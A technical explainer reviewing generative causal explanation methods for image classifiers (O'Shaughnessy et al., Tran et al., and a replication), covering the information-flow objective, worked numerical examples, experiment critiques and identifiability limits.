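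The last step uses the identity $I(\alpha;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\alpha)$. Consider a small example with two values of $\alpha$ and two values of $\beta$ for each. With the first $\alpha$, the classifier gives the two images probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 for class 1, which average 0.9. With the second, it gives 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The overall average is 0.6, so $H(Y)$ is 0.971 bits. The entropies for 0.9 and 0.3 are 0.469 and 0.881 bits, and their average, 0.675 bits, is $H(Y\mid\alpha)$. The estimated influence is the difference, 0.296 bits.

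We need several values of $\beta$ for each $\alpha$ because otherwise the estimate of $\alpha$'s influence would include that of $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ alone determines the output, and each class is equally likely. With one image per $\alpha$, every distribution in step 3 would put all its probability on one class, so the estimate would be 1 bit when the true influence is zero. With 25 images per $\alpha$, the error falls to about 0.03 bits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues draw 100 values of $\alpha$ and 25 of $\beta$ for each to explain the classifier of 3s and 8s, so every step requires 2,500 decoded images. Training takes 8,000 steps, or 20 million queries to the classifier.

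The estimate tells us how large the influence is, but to increase it we must also know how to change the decoder's weights $\theta$. Each generated image $x$ contributes to the gradient through a chain of three derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathcal C}{\partial\,p(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,p(y\mid x)}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor comes from the entropy formula and the third from the decoder. The second is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input, so class probabilities alone are not enough. The gradient passes through the classifier to the decoder, but only the decoder's weights change. The draws of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cause no difficulty because their distribution doesn't depend on the weights. The encoder is not used in the estimate and learns only from the data fidelity term.

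If a classifier returned only probabilities, we could approximate the missing gradient by changing one pixel at a time and querying it after each change. This would add 784 queries per image, or about two million per training step. We could also train a second network to imitate the classifier and use that network's gradients, but the factors would depend on how well it imitated the classifier.

Even with gradients, the influence term is slow to compute. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, reimplemented the method and found that a plain VAE for 3s and 8s took 5 minutes 24 seconds to train, or 34 minutes 25 seconds with the influence term. Across their three image tasks, the influence term made training take 4.7 to 6.4 times as long. They also tried to explain a classifier of film reviews. Their text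 VAE took over five hours to train by itself, so they added the influence term only afterwards, and no version improved its influence for more than three epochs. They conclude that the method works, but that its present implementation probably suits only small data sets and simple classifiers.

The estimate also depends on where the codes come from. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, train with a similar objective but object to drawing the causal factors independently, because useful concepts are often correlated. Suppose that half of the letters in a data set have both a middle and a bottom stroke, that the rest have neither, and that the classifier returns E when both are present. If we draw the two strokes independently, only a quarter of the letters have both, and the estimated influence is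 0.811 bits. With the combinations that occur in the data, it is 1 bit. Tran and colleagues encode the whole data set and use the resulting mixture of codes, which preserves the correlations. We can still use mutual information for the joint influence of these factors, because its equality with information flow requires $\alpha$ to be independent of $\beta$ but doesn't require the causal factors to be independent of each other.

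### A linear decoder and a straight boundary

In one case we can work out the best decoder by hand. Let the data have a standard Gaussian distribution in $N$ dimensions, with one causal factor and $N-1$ noncausal ones. The decoder is linear:

$$g(\alpha,\beta)=w_\alpha\,\alpha+W_\beta\,\beta+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\gamma$ in every direction. Changing $\alpha$ moves the generated point along the vector $w_\alpha$, and changing $\beta$ moves it along the columns of $W_\beta$. The classifier returns class 1 with probability $\Phi(a^\top x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Its decision boundary is straight, and the vector $a$ points directly across it.

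We expect $w_\alpha$ to point across the boundary too, since moving in that direction changes the output fastest. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues confirm this in their Proposition 3. If all columns have length $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, the objective is largest for every $\lambda>0$ when $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$ and the columns of $W_\beta$ are perpendicular to $a$ and to each other.

The proof treats the two terms separately. The generated points are symmetric around the origin, so each class has probability one half whatever the directions, and $H(Y)$ is constant. To maximise influence we therefore only have to minimise $H(Y\mid\alpha)$. Averaging the classifier's output over $\beta$ and the noise gives

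$$P(Y=1\mid\alpha)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,a^\top w_\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\|W_\beta^\top a\|^2+\gamma\|a\|^2}}\right).$$

A fraction with a larger absolute value puts the probability further from one half, which lowers the entropy. The numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$. The denominator is smallest when $W_\beta^\top a=0$, so that changing $\beta$ moves the point parallel to the boundary and does not change the output. Meeting both conditions minimises the entropy at every value of $\alpha$, and therefore the average entropy. Data fidelity is highest when the generated points have the same covariance as the data, and any decoder with perpendicular columns of the right length achieves this. The decoder that maximises the influence is one of these, so it maximises both terms.

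For example, let $N=2$, $a=(2,0)$ and $\gamma=0.1$, so that both columns have length $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$. If $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$, the numerator at $\alpha=1$ is $2\times0.949=1.897$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{1+0+0.4}=1.183$, so the probability is $\Phi(1.604)=0.946$. If we turn both columns by 45 degrees, the numerator falls to 1.342. The denominator rises to $\sqrt{1+1.8+0.4}=1.789$ because $\beta$ now also moves points across the boundary.

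| Angle between $w_\alpha$ and $a$ | $P(Y=1\mid\alpha=1)$ | Influence $\mathcal C$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.946 | 0.46 |
| 45° | 0.773 | 0.19 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 |

In all three rows, the two columns are perpendicular and the generated points have variance $0.9+0.1=1$ in every direction, as the data do. Training a generative model on the data alone would therefore not favor any row over the others. The influence term determines which row training selects, however small its relative weight.

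The result depends on fixing the lengths of the columns. If $w_\alpha$ could grow, $\alpha$ would move points further from the boundary and have more influence. Data fidelity would fall, but near its maximum a small increase in length barely reduces it, while the gain in influence is proportional to the increase. For any finite $\lambda$, the best decoder would therefore exaggerate the variation across the boundary at least slightly. A neural network decoder has no fixed limit on the corresponding scale, so it too could generate class differences somewhat larger than those in the data.

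### When the two terms conflict

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' second example is an "and" classifier in two dimensions. It has two perpendicular boundaries and gives class 1 a high probability only if a point is on the positive side of both. The example has two causal factors and no noncausal ones.

The influence is now greatest when both columns point in the same direction, along the diagonal between the two normals. If there is no noise and the boundaries are sharp, $\alpha$ determines the output, so the influence is the output's entropy. When the columns are perpendicular, the generated points cover the plane and a quarter of them are in class 1, which gives an influence of 0.811 bits. When both columns lie along the diagonal, all the points lie on one line and half of them are in class 1, which gives 1 bit.

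But this decoder never generates a point that meets only one of the two conditions. Anyone who looked at its output would see a single feature that turns class 1 on and off, and would not discover that the classifier has two requirements. Half of the data meets exactly one condition, so data fidelity is very poor. As $\lambda$ increases, the two columns move away from the diagonal in opposite directions and approach a right angle. (At exactly a right angle, rotating the pair would change neither term, a problem that returns when we ask whether the learned factors are the only possible ones.)

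### Choosing the number of factors and λ

Nobody knows beforehand how many factors the classifier uses or how much weight data fidelity needs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest treating the objective as a constrained problem, maximizing the influence while keeping data fidelity at an acceptable level or higher. This leads to a procedure for choosing the number of causal factors $K$, the number of noncausal factors $L$, and $\lambda$.

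The training procedure starts with noncausal factors only, ignoring the classifier, and adds factors until data fidelity stops improving. This sets the total number of factors and the target data fidelity. The procedure then converts one noncausal factor into a causal one and increases $\lambda$ until data fidelity is close to the target again. It repeats this step until the influence stops rising, then uses the settings from just before the influence levelled off. For 3s and 8s, this gave one causal factor, seven noncausal factors and $\lambda=0.05$. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, it gave two causal factors, four noncausal factors and the same $\lambda$.

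Verhoeven and colleagues found the procedure vague, and there was no code for it. They had to decide when a value had levelled off and how close was close enough, and they set the second at a tolerance of 5%. For 3s and 8s, their version gave one causal factor, nine noncausal ones and $\lambda=0.001$, the smallest value they tried. This weight is fifty times smaller than the original, yet they report no significant difference in the results. That is reassuring for a pair of digits, where a single feature separates the classes, but the "and" classifier shows that we can't expect results to be this insensitive to $\lambda$ in general.

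The procedure also stops too early if we want a separate factor for each of the classifier's reasons. Suppose a face classifier returns class 1 for anyone with a beard or a moustache. A decoder could use one causal factor for whether there is any facial hair and a noncausal factor for which kind. The influence would already be as large as possible with $K=1$, and data fidelity could be perfect, so the procedure would stop at an explanation that is correct but doesn't separate beards from moustaches. A related question, raised in the summary of the reviews of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper, is how the method would scale to a classifier that depends on many factors, which experiments with one or two causal factors don't answer.

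The user must also choose the size of the decoder. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose a large value of $\mathcal C$ as a certificate that the generative model is big enough, because it limits the error rate when predicting the classifier's output from $\alpha$ alone. In the clothing example, $\mathcal C$ reached 1.03 nats out of a possible 1.10, which implies an error below 5%. However, the certificate doesn't cover image quality, so we need to check data fidelity separately. When they cut the number of filters in each convolutional layer from 64 to 8, the causal factors still roughly separated what mattered to the classifier from what didn't, but the generated clothes no longer looked much like the training images.

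### Checking that the noncausal factors have no influence

Only Proposition 3 guarantees that $\beta$ has no effect on the classifier's output, and it assumes Gaussian data, a linear decoder and a single straight decision boundary. Real data is not Gaussian, and with a neural network decoder, zero influence is only a goal of training.

A high value of $\mathcal C$ does leave little room for $\beta$ to have any influence. The uncertainty that remains once we know $\alpha$ has two parts:

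$$H(Y\mid\alpha)=I(\beta;Y\mid\alpha)+H(Y\mid\alpha,\beta).$$

Neither part can be negative, so $I(\beta;Y\mid\alpha)$ is at most $H(Y)-\mathcal C$. In the clothing example this is at most 0.07 nats, or 0.1 bits. The bound is less useful when the classifier is often unsure. In the linear example with $w_\alpha$ parallel to $a$, the bound is 0.54 bits, though the true influence of $\beta$ is zero.

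It is better to measure the influence directly, and the images from the training step are enough to do so. For each $\alpha$, compare the entropy of the averaged probabilities with the average entropy for the individual images. In the tiny example above, these come to 0.675 and 0.647 bits when averaged over both values of $\alpha$, so the influence of $\beta$ is about 0.028 bits, against 0.296 for $\alpha$. (With a noisy decoder, the figure for $\beta$ also includes the effect of the noise.)

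### Reading the explanation from a sweep

The trained model's coordinates are numbered but unnamed. To find out what one of them does, we encode an image, change that coordinate in small steps while keeping the others fixed, decode each result, and run the classifier on each decoded image. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call this a *latent factor sweep*. They show the decoded images in a row, with the reconstruction of the original image in the centre, and colour each image's border by its predicted class.

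For a global explanation, we sweep the same coordinate for many images and look for changes that appear in every row. If closing the loop of a 3 changes the border colour in each row, then the loop affects this classifier's output. Sweeping a noncausal factor should change the picture, perhaps by slanting the digit, but not the border colour.

A local explanation starts from the code of one image. Suppose the classifier's output switches from 3 to 8 near $\alpha=0$, and the encoder places an 8 at $\alpha=0.3$, close to the boundary. Decreasing $\alpha$ slightly past 0 shows how the 8's loop would have to open for the classifier to return 3. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest using the model for counterfactual explanations too, because this search involves only a few coordinates instead of hundreds of pixels. Small steps help when the change is subtle. For a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s,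 they show the left branch of a 4 gradually bending over to complete the loop of a 9 while the stem stays in place.

The viewer has to supply the name "loop". One reviewer doubted that generated samples would help in complex cases, where the viewer doesn't already know which features distinguish the classes. Sweeps are also harder to read when the classifier has several classes. When Tran and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of the letters A to F, changing a single factor turned an E into several other letters, which did not reveal what the factor represented. Their own model gives each concept an on-off switch, so removing the middle stroke from an E produces a C.

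## What did the experiments on image classifiers find?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested their method on three small classifiers, two for handwritten digits and one for clothes. The causal factors changed each classifier's output, while the noncausal factors mostly changed the style of the picture. Tran and colleagues then tried the method on six letters and got a causal factor that altered several strokes at once, so they built a generative model with a separate switch for each stroke.

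### Digits and clothes

The digit images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixels, and the clothing images came from Fashion-MNIST, which uses the same format. Each classifier had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers.

| Classes | Test accuracy | Causal factors ($K$) | Noncausal factors ($L$) | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 99.6% | 1 | 7 | 0.05 |
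| 1, 4, 9 | 99.6% | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| T-shirt, dress, coat | 95.2% | 2 | 4 | 0.05 |

In the first experiment, changing $\alpha$ turned 3s into 8s and 8s into 3s, and the classifier's output changed with them. The thickness and skew of the digits stayed much the same. Changing the noncausal factors altered thickness, skew and rotation but not the output.

With 1s, 4s and 9s, the two noncausal factors again controlled rotation and thickness, but one of the causal factors separated more than one pair of digits. When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing this factor turned a 4 into a 9 and then into a 1. A viewer can follow this with three digits, but the factor is hard to name.

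### Two numerical tests

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran two numerical tests on the clothing classifier to see how much each latent factor matters, since a few rows of generated pictures don't show this. The first measures the information flow from each of the six factors to the output.

For the second, they encode each validation image, replace one of its factors with a random draw from the standard Gaussian prior, decode the result, and record how often the classifier is still correct. They also record its accuracy on images encoded and decoded with no factor changed. This is the right baseline because the VAE loses some detail that the classifier may have needed.

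If a classifier of 3s and 8s responded only to $\alpha$, with the boundary at $\alpha=0$, randomising $\alpha$ would put it on the wrong side half of the time, so accuracy would fall to about 50%. Randomising a factor that the classifier ignores would leave accuracy at the baseline. Older tests of this kind remove information by masking pixels, which can produce images unlike anything in the data. Changing a latent factor is meant to avoid that.

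The clothing classifier behaved as the method predicts. The information flow was large from the two causal factors and small from the four noncausal ones. Randomising a causal factor lowered accuracy significantly, while randomising a noncausal factor had a negligible effect. The values for individual factors appear only as bars in a chart, so we can't say by how many percentage points randomising each one lowered accuracy. The text gives only the joint influence of the two causal factors.

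Verhoeven and colleagues ran both tests on all three classifiers and found the same pattern, though they too give the results only as charts. They had to write almost all of their code from scratch because the original code did not run at first, though its authors have since rewritten it. Since the replication used the same network designs and settings, it shows that the published description is enough to reproduce the published results, but not that the method would work for a different kind of image.

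The accuracy test can also miss a factor that affects the output, because it compares the output with the true label. Suppose that the classifier that returns 8 for every 3 written with a thick pen makes no other mistakes, that half of the digits are 3s, and that half of the 3s and half of the 8s are thick. Its accuracy is 75%. Randomising the thickness changes the output for half of the 3s, but as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so accuracy stays at 75%. We would conclude that thickness has no influence, even though its information flow is 0.311 bits. Counting how often the output changes would avoid this problem. It would also fit O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' principle that an explanation should be derived from the classifier's output, not the true classes.

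One reviewer noticed that the two tests rank the importance of the causal factors differently. Information flow was higher from $\alpha_2$ than from $\alpha_1$, but randomising $\alpha_2$ reduced accuracy less than randomising $\alpha_1$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not explain this difference in the published paper.

It need not be a mistake. As with the exclusive-or classifier, the flow from one factor can miss an effect that depends on another factor. The accuracy test can detect such an effect because it keeps the other factors at the values they have in each image. For example, a classifier might return "coat" whenever $\alpha_2$ is on, which happens in 10% of images. For the rest, it returns "dress" if $\alpha_1$ and a third factor differ and "T-shirt" if they agree, where these two factors are independent and each is equally likely to be on or off. The flow is zero from $\alpha_1$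 and 0.47 bits from $\alpha_2$, but randomising $\alpha_1$ changes 45% of the outputs, while randomising $\alpha_2$ changes only 18%.

The reason could also be that the flow reflects changes in confidence that never change the predicted class. Computing the flow from each factor while holding the others fixed would help decide between these explanations, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues don't report it.

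### Easy tasks and unlike baselines

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare their explanations of a 3 and an 8 with those of four popular methods:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image.
- DeepSHAP divides the credit for the output among the pixels, using a rule from game theory.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
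- L2X trains a second network to pick out the patches that are most informative about the output.

All four return a map of important pixels or patches. Two of the paper's reviewers objected that such a map can hardly be compared with a row of generated digits, since they are different kinds of explanation. I agree. The pictures show that a saliency map can't separate the loop from the rotation, but this is true of saliency maps by definition, and it isn't evidence of how well the new method works.

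One of these reviewers asked for a comparison with other generative models that learn disentangled factors, such as the $\beta$-VAE. This would have been more informative because an ordinary VAE might happen to have a coordinate that closes the loop of a 3. If so, we could train it without the classifier, measure the flow from each coordinate, and show the user the one with the highest flow. Training would be much faster, since the influence term accounts for most of the training time. The linear example suggests that this method would usually do worse. Verhoeven and colleagues trained VAEs without the influence term, but they report only how long the training took.

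One reviewer also thought that explaining a classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would require a generative model about as large as the classifier. In the clothing experiment, the VAE was much smaller. Going by the published layer sizes, it has about 324,000 parameters, while the classifier has about 1.2 million. I expect the difficulty to depend more on the images than on the classifier, since explaining even a tiny classifier of photographs would require a generative model that can produce photographs.

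Another objection was that the causal factor is "un-nameable and coarse-grained". O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that more interpretable factors would improve the explanations, and leave this to future work.

The digits make that work look easier than it is, because everyone already knows what separates a 3 from an 8. A classifier that is right 99.6% of the time very probably responds to the shape of the digit, so the explanation confirms what we would have guessed. A harder test would be to train a classifier on data where every 8 is thick and every 3 is thin, then explain it using digits of all thicknesses. If the method works, $\alpha$ should control thickness. Parafita and Vitrià's coloured shapes contained a shortcut of this kind, but none of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' image experiments did.

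### One factor that alters several strokes

Tran and colleagues used a classifier of handwritten letters A to F from the EMNIST data set. They trained O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model with ten latent factors, three of them causal, and examined the causal factor with the largest influence.

To see what the factor did, the researchers changed it for each letter until the classifier's output changed. One D gained a middle stroke and became a B, and another D became a C. For As and Bs, the factor affected the middle stroke but also the shape of the right stroke, which made no difference to the output. So the factor had a large influence, but no short description captured what it stood for.

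Training does not prevent this, because the influence term covers the causal factors jointly, not one by one.

The comparison is limited because Tran and colleagues show only one of the three causal factors, give no numbers for how often it mixes strokes, and do not report using the procedure for choosing $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. Better settings might have given a cleaner factor. But a sweep that turns one D into a B and the next into a C is hard to interpret whatever the settings, and a user could not know that better ones existed.

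They want an explanation that fits into a sentence, such as "this is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke, and does not have a right stroke". The concepts in such a sentence must be either present or absent, so a factor that varies by degree does not suit it.

### A switch for each stroke

In Tran and colleagues' model, each concept has two latent variables. The *switch* $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The *concept-specific variant* $\alpha_i$ describes what the concept looks like when it is present, such as the length of the stroke. The decoder receives only their product,

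$$\psi_i=\gamma_i\,\alpha_i,$$

along with several *global variants* $\beta$, such as skew, which do not belong to any one concept. If the switch is off, the product is zero whatever the value of $\alpha_i$. A missing stroke therefore has no length, as we would want.

The notation is confusing because $\alpha$ now has a different meaning. Here the switches $\gamma$ are the causal factors, and the variants $\alpha_i$ are meant to have no effect on the output. The model for the letters has three switches, three variants and seven global variants.

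To generate the variants, Tran and colleagues take the absolute value of a Gaussian draw and add 0.5, so a concept has a value of at least 0.5 when present and 0 when absent. With a standard Gaussian, about 38% of the values would be within 0.5 of zero, where the product is almost the same whether the switch is on or off. In a comparison averaged over ten runs, their distribution greatly increased the effect of the switches on the output.

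The switches also make training harder, because a variable that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. During training, a smooth approximation that can take values between 0 and 1 replaces each switch.

The training objective rewards data fidelity, as before, and the joint influence of the switches, $I(\gamma;Y)$. It also penalizes concepts that would be hard to interpret.

### The letter E

For the six letters, the model found a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. To explain why the classifier called a letter an E, we reverse one switch at a time, decode the result, and query the classifier again:

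| Stroke | In the E | After the change | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | present | absent | F |
| Middle | present | absent | C |
| Right | absent | present | B |

This gives the sentence that Tran and colleagues wanted. The classifier returned E because the letter has a bottom stroke (otherwise F), has a middle stroke (otherwise C), and does not have a right stroke (otherwise B). Each part corresponds to an intervention that we can see and repeat. Each part also includes the letter the classifier would have returned instead, which a saliency map does not show.

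Changing the variants made the bottom or middle stroke longer or shorter, or altered the shape of the right stroke, with only a small effect on the classifier's output. The global variants changed the skew and width of the whole letter. As with $\beta$ in the original method, however, training does not penalise the variants' influence on the output. A very short bottom stroke could still turn an E into an F, so the variants' influence is also worth measuring.

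### Switches that depend on one another

If we write the bottom, middle and right strokes in that order, E is 110. One code for all six letters that fits the changes above is A = 011, B = 111, C = 100, D = 101, E = 110 and F = 010. No letter uses 000 or 001.

Drawing correlated causal factors independently distorts the estimate of their influence. If each switch were independently set on or off with equal probability, a quarter of the generated images would have one of the two unused combinations. The classifier would still return a letter for each of these images, and those outputs would count towards the estimate.

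Tran and colleagues instead estimate how often each combination occurs in the data. For each image $x$, the encoder gives the probability that each switch is on. They multiply these to get the probability of each combination for that image, and then average over the images in the current batch $X$:

$$p^*(\gamma)\approx\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\prod_{i=1}^{M}q(\gamma_i\mid x),$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts. The switches are independent for each image, but they need not be independent on average. Suppose that a batch has one E and one D, and that the encoder is certain of both. The combinations 110 and 101 each get a probability of one half. The middle stroke is present half of the time and so is the right stroke, but never both at once.

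With three switches, there are only eight combinations, so we can go through all of them and sample only the variants. But the number of combinations doubles with every new concept, and 20 concepts would give more than a million. The method therefore suits classifiers whose outputs depend on a handful of concepts, which Tran and colleagues believe is often the case.

Mutual information still equals information flow for all the switches together, but it may not for a single switch. For example, a letter's middle stroke may share information with the output partly because it tends to occur with another stroke in the data.

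### Penalties for changes that are hard to read

A large influence doesn't make a concept useful. A switch that replaced an E with an A would change the output every time, but it would tell us nothing about why the classifier returned E. To discourage such switches, Tran and colleagues add two penalties:

- The *compactness* penalty is proportional to how much the image changes when we reverse a switch.
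- The *directional* penalty applies when turning a switch on removes ink, or when turning it off adds ink.

Suppose that turning off the bottom stroke of an E removes 20 pixels of ink from a 32 by 32 image. With the weights used for the letters, and absolute differences as the measure of change, the compactness penalty is $\tfrac13\times50\times\tfrac{20}{1024}\approx0.3$, where the factor of one third comes from averaging over the three concepts. There is no directional penalty. Now suppose that turning off a switch replaces the E with an A, removing 60 pixels and adding 80. The compactness penalty is 2.3 and the directional penalty is $\tfrac13\times1000\times\tfrac{80}{1024}\approx26$. The influence term can contribute at most $50\ln 6\approx90$ for all three switches together, so the penalty for the second kind of switch is large by comparison.

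These penalties work well for letters, which people write by adding strokes, but they also limit which explanations the model can produce. If a classifier responded to the slant of a letter, the true explanation would involve moving ink, which the directional penalty discourages. The model might then put slant among the global variants, where a user would not look for causes. Tran and colleagues present the penalties as a way for users to express their preferences about explanations, and expect other kinds of data to need different penalties. But choosing a penalty also means assuming something about how the classifier works, and that assumption may be wrong.

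### Measuring the effect of the switches

To summarise a switch's effect on many images, Tran and colleagues calculate a *transition probability* for each pair of classes. Take all the images for which the classifier returns $u$, set switch $i$ to the value $d$, and count the fraction for which it now returns $v$:

$$w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=d)}=P\big(\text{new output }v\mid\text{old output }u,\ do(\gamma_i=d)\big).$$

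If the classifier returns E for 100 images and turning off the bottom stroke changes 80 of these outputs to F, the transition probability from E to F is 0.8. A graph for each stroke shows these probabilities as arrows between the letters, leaving out any below 0.1. These graphs give a global explanation of the classifier. For example, the graph for the bottom stroke shows that this stroke distinguishes E from F and B from A.

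Adding up the transition probabilities gives the *total transition effect* (TTE), their measure of how much a whole set of concepts affects the classifier:

$$\text{TTE}=\frac1M\sum_{i}\sum_{u,v}\Big(w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=1)}+w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=0)}\Big).$$

The printed formula can't be right, because the inner sum includes pairs where $v=u$. Every image has some output after the intervention, so the probabilities for each $u$ add up to 1. The TTE would then always be twice the number of classes, or 12 for the letters, even if the switches did nothing. But the results vary between runs, so the calculation presumably left out the images whose output did not change.

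With that correction, the TTE is zero if reversing a switch never changes the output, and it equals the number of classes if reversing a switch always does. For the letter code above, reversing the right stroke always produces another letter. Reversing either the bottom or the middle stroke produces another letter for four of the six letters and an unused combination for the other two. If the classifier keeps its old output for the unused combinations, the TTE is $(4+4+6)/3\approx4.7$ out of 6.

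Unlike the joint information flow, the TTE covers each switch separately, and it uses the encoded data instead of codes drawn from a prior. It is also easier to explain to a user. But it counts any change of output, so a switch that replaces an E with an A would get the maximum score. A high TTE shows that the switches affect the classifier's output, but it doesn't show whether anyone can understand them.

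### What each part contributed

Tran and colleagues trained the model ten times with the estimated prior, ten times with the VAE's own prior and ten times without the influence term. They did this for the letters, for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and for the same three classes of clothes as before. All the runs used the penalties.

With the VAE's own prior, some runs had a high estimated influence but a low TTE. The switches seemed to affect the classifier when the model drew them independently, yet reversing them for encoded images changed few outputs. With the estimated prior, the two measures agreed more closely. The paper reports these results only in plots, so we can't say how large the improvement was or how many runs failed.

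Without the influence term, the model did not find concepts that affected the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' experiments lacked this kind of control, and the result supports their central idea that training should involve the classifier. Tran and colleagues also tried variational sparse coding, an existing model that combines switches with continuous values but doesn't use the classifier, and found that it did not produce useful concepts for the letters. Neither result shows what an ordinary VAE would have done in the original experiments, because the model and the penalties are different.

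Without the penalties, one switch for the digits replaced 4s, 7s and 9s with 1s. It had a large influence on the classifier's output but did not explain what makes a digit a 1. With the penalties, the model found a top stroke and a middle stroke. Removing the top stroke of a 7 gives a 1, which is an explanation a person can use.

The concepts also varied from one run to the next. Tran and colleagues warn that users could keep retraining until they see concepts they like, and say this problem is common to explanations based on deep generative models. To measure consistency, they compared the transition probabilities of different runs after matching up the switches as well as possible. The penalties made the runs more similar by this measure. However, the comparison included only the four runs out of ten with the largest causal effect, to leave out failed training, so it shows how similar the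 successful runs are but not what a user should expect from a single run.

In the paper's 2022 version, published at AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, Tran and colleagues again claim to discover useful concepts on several data sets. The data sets in the 2021 version all contain small greyscale images. These images are a harder test than a pair of digits, but results on them don't answer the reviewers' question about photographs.

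### Replications and user studies

Verhoeven and colleagues' 2021 study is the only independent replication found of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method, and none was found of Tran and colleagues' method. No replications, practical applications or user studies of either method from 2025 or 2026 were found, though some may exist. The evidence that these explanations work is therefore several years old and comes from small classifiers.

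The closest user study is of StylEx, which explains a classifier with a different kind of generative model, a generative adversarial network. *[Re] Explaining in Style* replicated StylEx and included a study with 54 participants to assess whether the generated images were distinct and coherent. It also found that, by a standard measure, generated images differed more from real ones as more attributes changed at once. The same might well happen with other generative models, but the replication didn't test either method discussed here.

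O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call for more research on how people understand explanations. They also warn that their method may be especially open to the criticism that it gives false assurance, because it explains one neural network with another that is also hard to understand.

A user study would need a classifier that makes systematic mistakes, such as the one that confuses thick 3s with 8s, because anyone who can read digits could already predict the output of a classifier that is right 99.6% of the time. The study could show people the sweeps and ask them to predict what the classifier will return for new images. It would have to compare their predictions with those of people who have seen only examples of the classifier's outputs.

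## Are the learned latent factors the only possible ones?

Tran and colleagues' concepts varied from one training run to the next. Failed training can explain some of this, but even perfect training on unlimited data would not determine a unique set of latent factors, because many different codes generate exactly the same images. A model is *identifiable* if any two versions of it that produce the same distribution of images have the same latent factors, up to harmless differences such as their order. A VAE with a Gaussian prior is not identifiable, and the influence term in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' objective rules out only some of the alternative factors.

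### Rotating the latent code

Suppose a decoder $g$ has two latent factors, thickness $z_1$ and slant $z_2$, both drawn from a standard Gaussian. We can build a second decoder with different factors in four steps:

1. Rotate the code. Let $z'=Rz$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix, so $R^\top R=I$. For a rotation of 45 degrees, $z'_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z'_2=(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$.
2. Check the distribution of $z'$. A rotated Gaussian is still Gaussian, its mean is still zero, and its covariance is $RIR^\top=I$. The rotated code therefore has the same prior as the original one.
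3. Let the new decoder undo the rotation before it does anything else: $g'(z')=g(R^\top z')$.
4. Draw codes from the prior and decode them. Since $g'(Rz)=g(z)$, the new decoder produces every image with the same probability as the old one.

Both decoders fit any collection of images equally well, however large, but they give different explanations. Increasing $z'_1$ by 1 while keeping $z'_2$ fixed adds 0.71 to both the thickness and the slant, so a sweep over $z'_1$ would show the digit getting thicker and more slanted at the same time.

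*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that fitting a VAE guarantees nothing about its latent factors, because training ensures only that the distribution of generated images matches that of the data.

### The impossibility theorem

The Gaussian may seem to be the problem, since most distributions change when we rotate them. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that other priors don't help by themselves. Their theorem has two conditions: there are at least two latent factors, and the prior has a density that is a product of one density per factor,

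$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^d p(z_i),\qquad d>1.$$

Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$. Each new factor $f_i(z)$ therefore depends on all the old ones.

For two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, we can construct such a map by converting each factor to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. A 45-degree rotation turns the code $(0.9,\,0.5)$, with one high factor and one average factor, into $(0.82,\,0.82)$, with two fairly high ones. Across all codes, the new factors are still uniform and independent.

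If a method recovers the factors of one model perfectly, it must fail for the equivalent model whose factors are $f(z)$, and we can't tell from the images which model produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this is true even with infinite data, but that the theorem doesn't account for any structure real generative processes may have. The theorem covers arbitrary decoders, so if we know something about how the factors change the image, we may be able to rule out all the alternatives.

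### What the influence term leaves open

The theorem assumes that we observe only the images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also query the classifier, and the results distinguish some decoders that generate the same images. In the linear example with one boundary, turning the causal direction by 45 degrees mixed $\alpha$ with $\beta$ and reduced the influence from 0.46 to 0.19 bits.

A rotation within $\alpha$ has no such effect. If $\alpha'=R\alpha$, then knowing $\alpha'$ is equivalent to knowing $\alpha$, so

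$$I(\alpha';Y)=I(\alpha;Y).$$

Data fidelity doesn't change either if $\mathcal D$ depends only on the distribution of generated images. For any $\lambda$, the objective therefore has the same value for every rotation. If there are two or more causal factors, they may be meaningful as a group even though an individual factor, such as "factor 1", is not.

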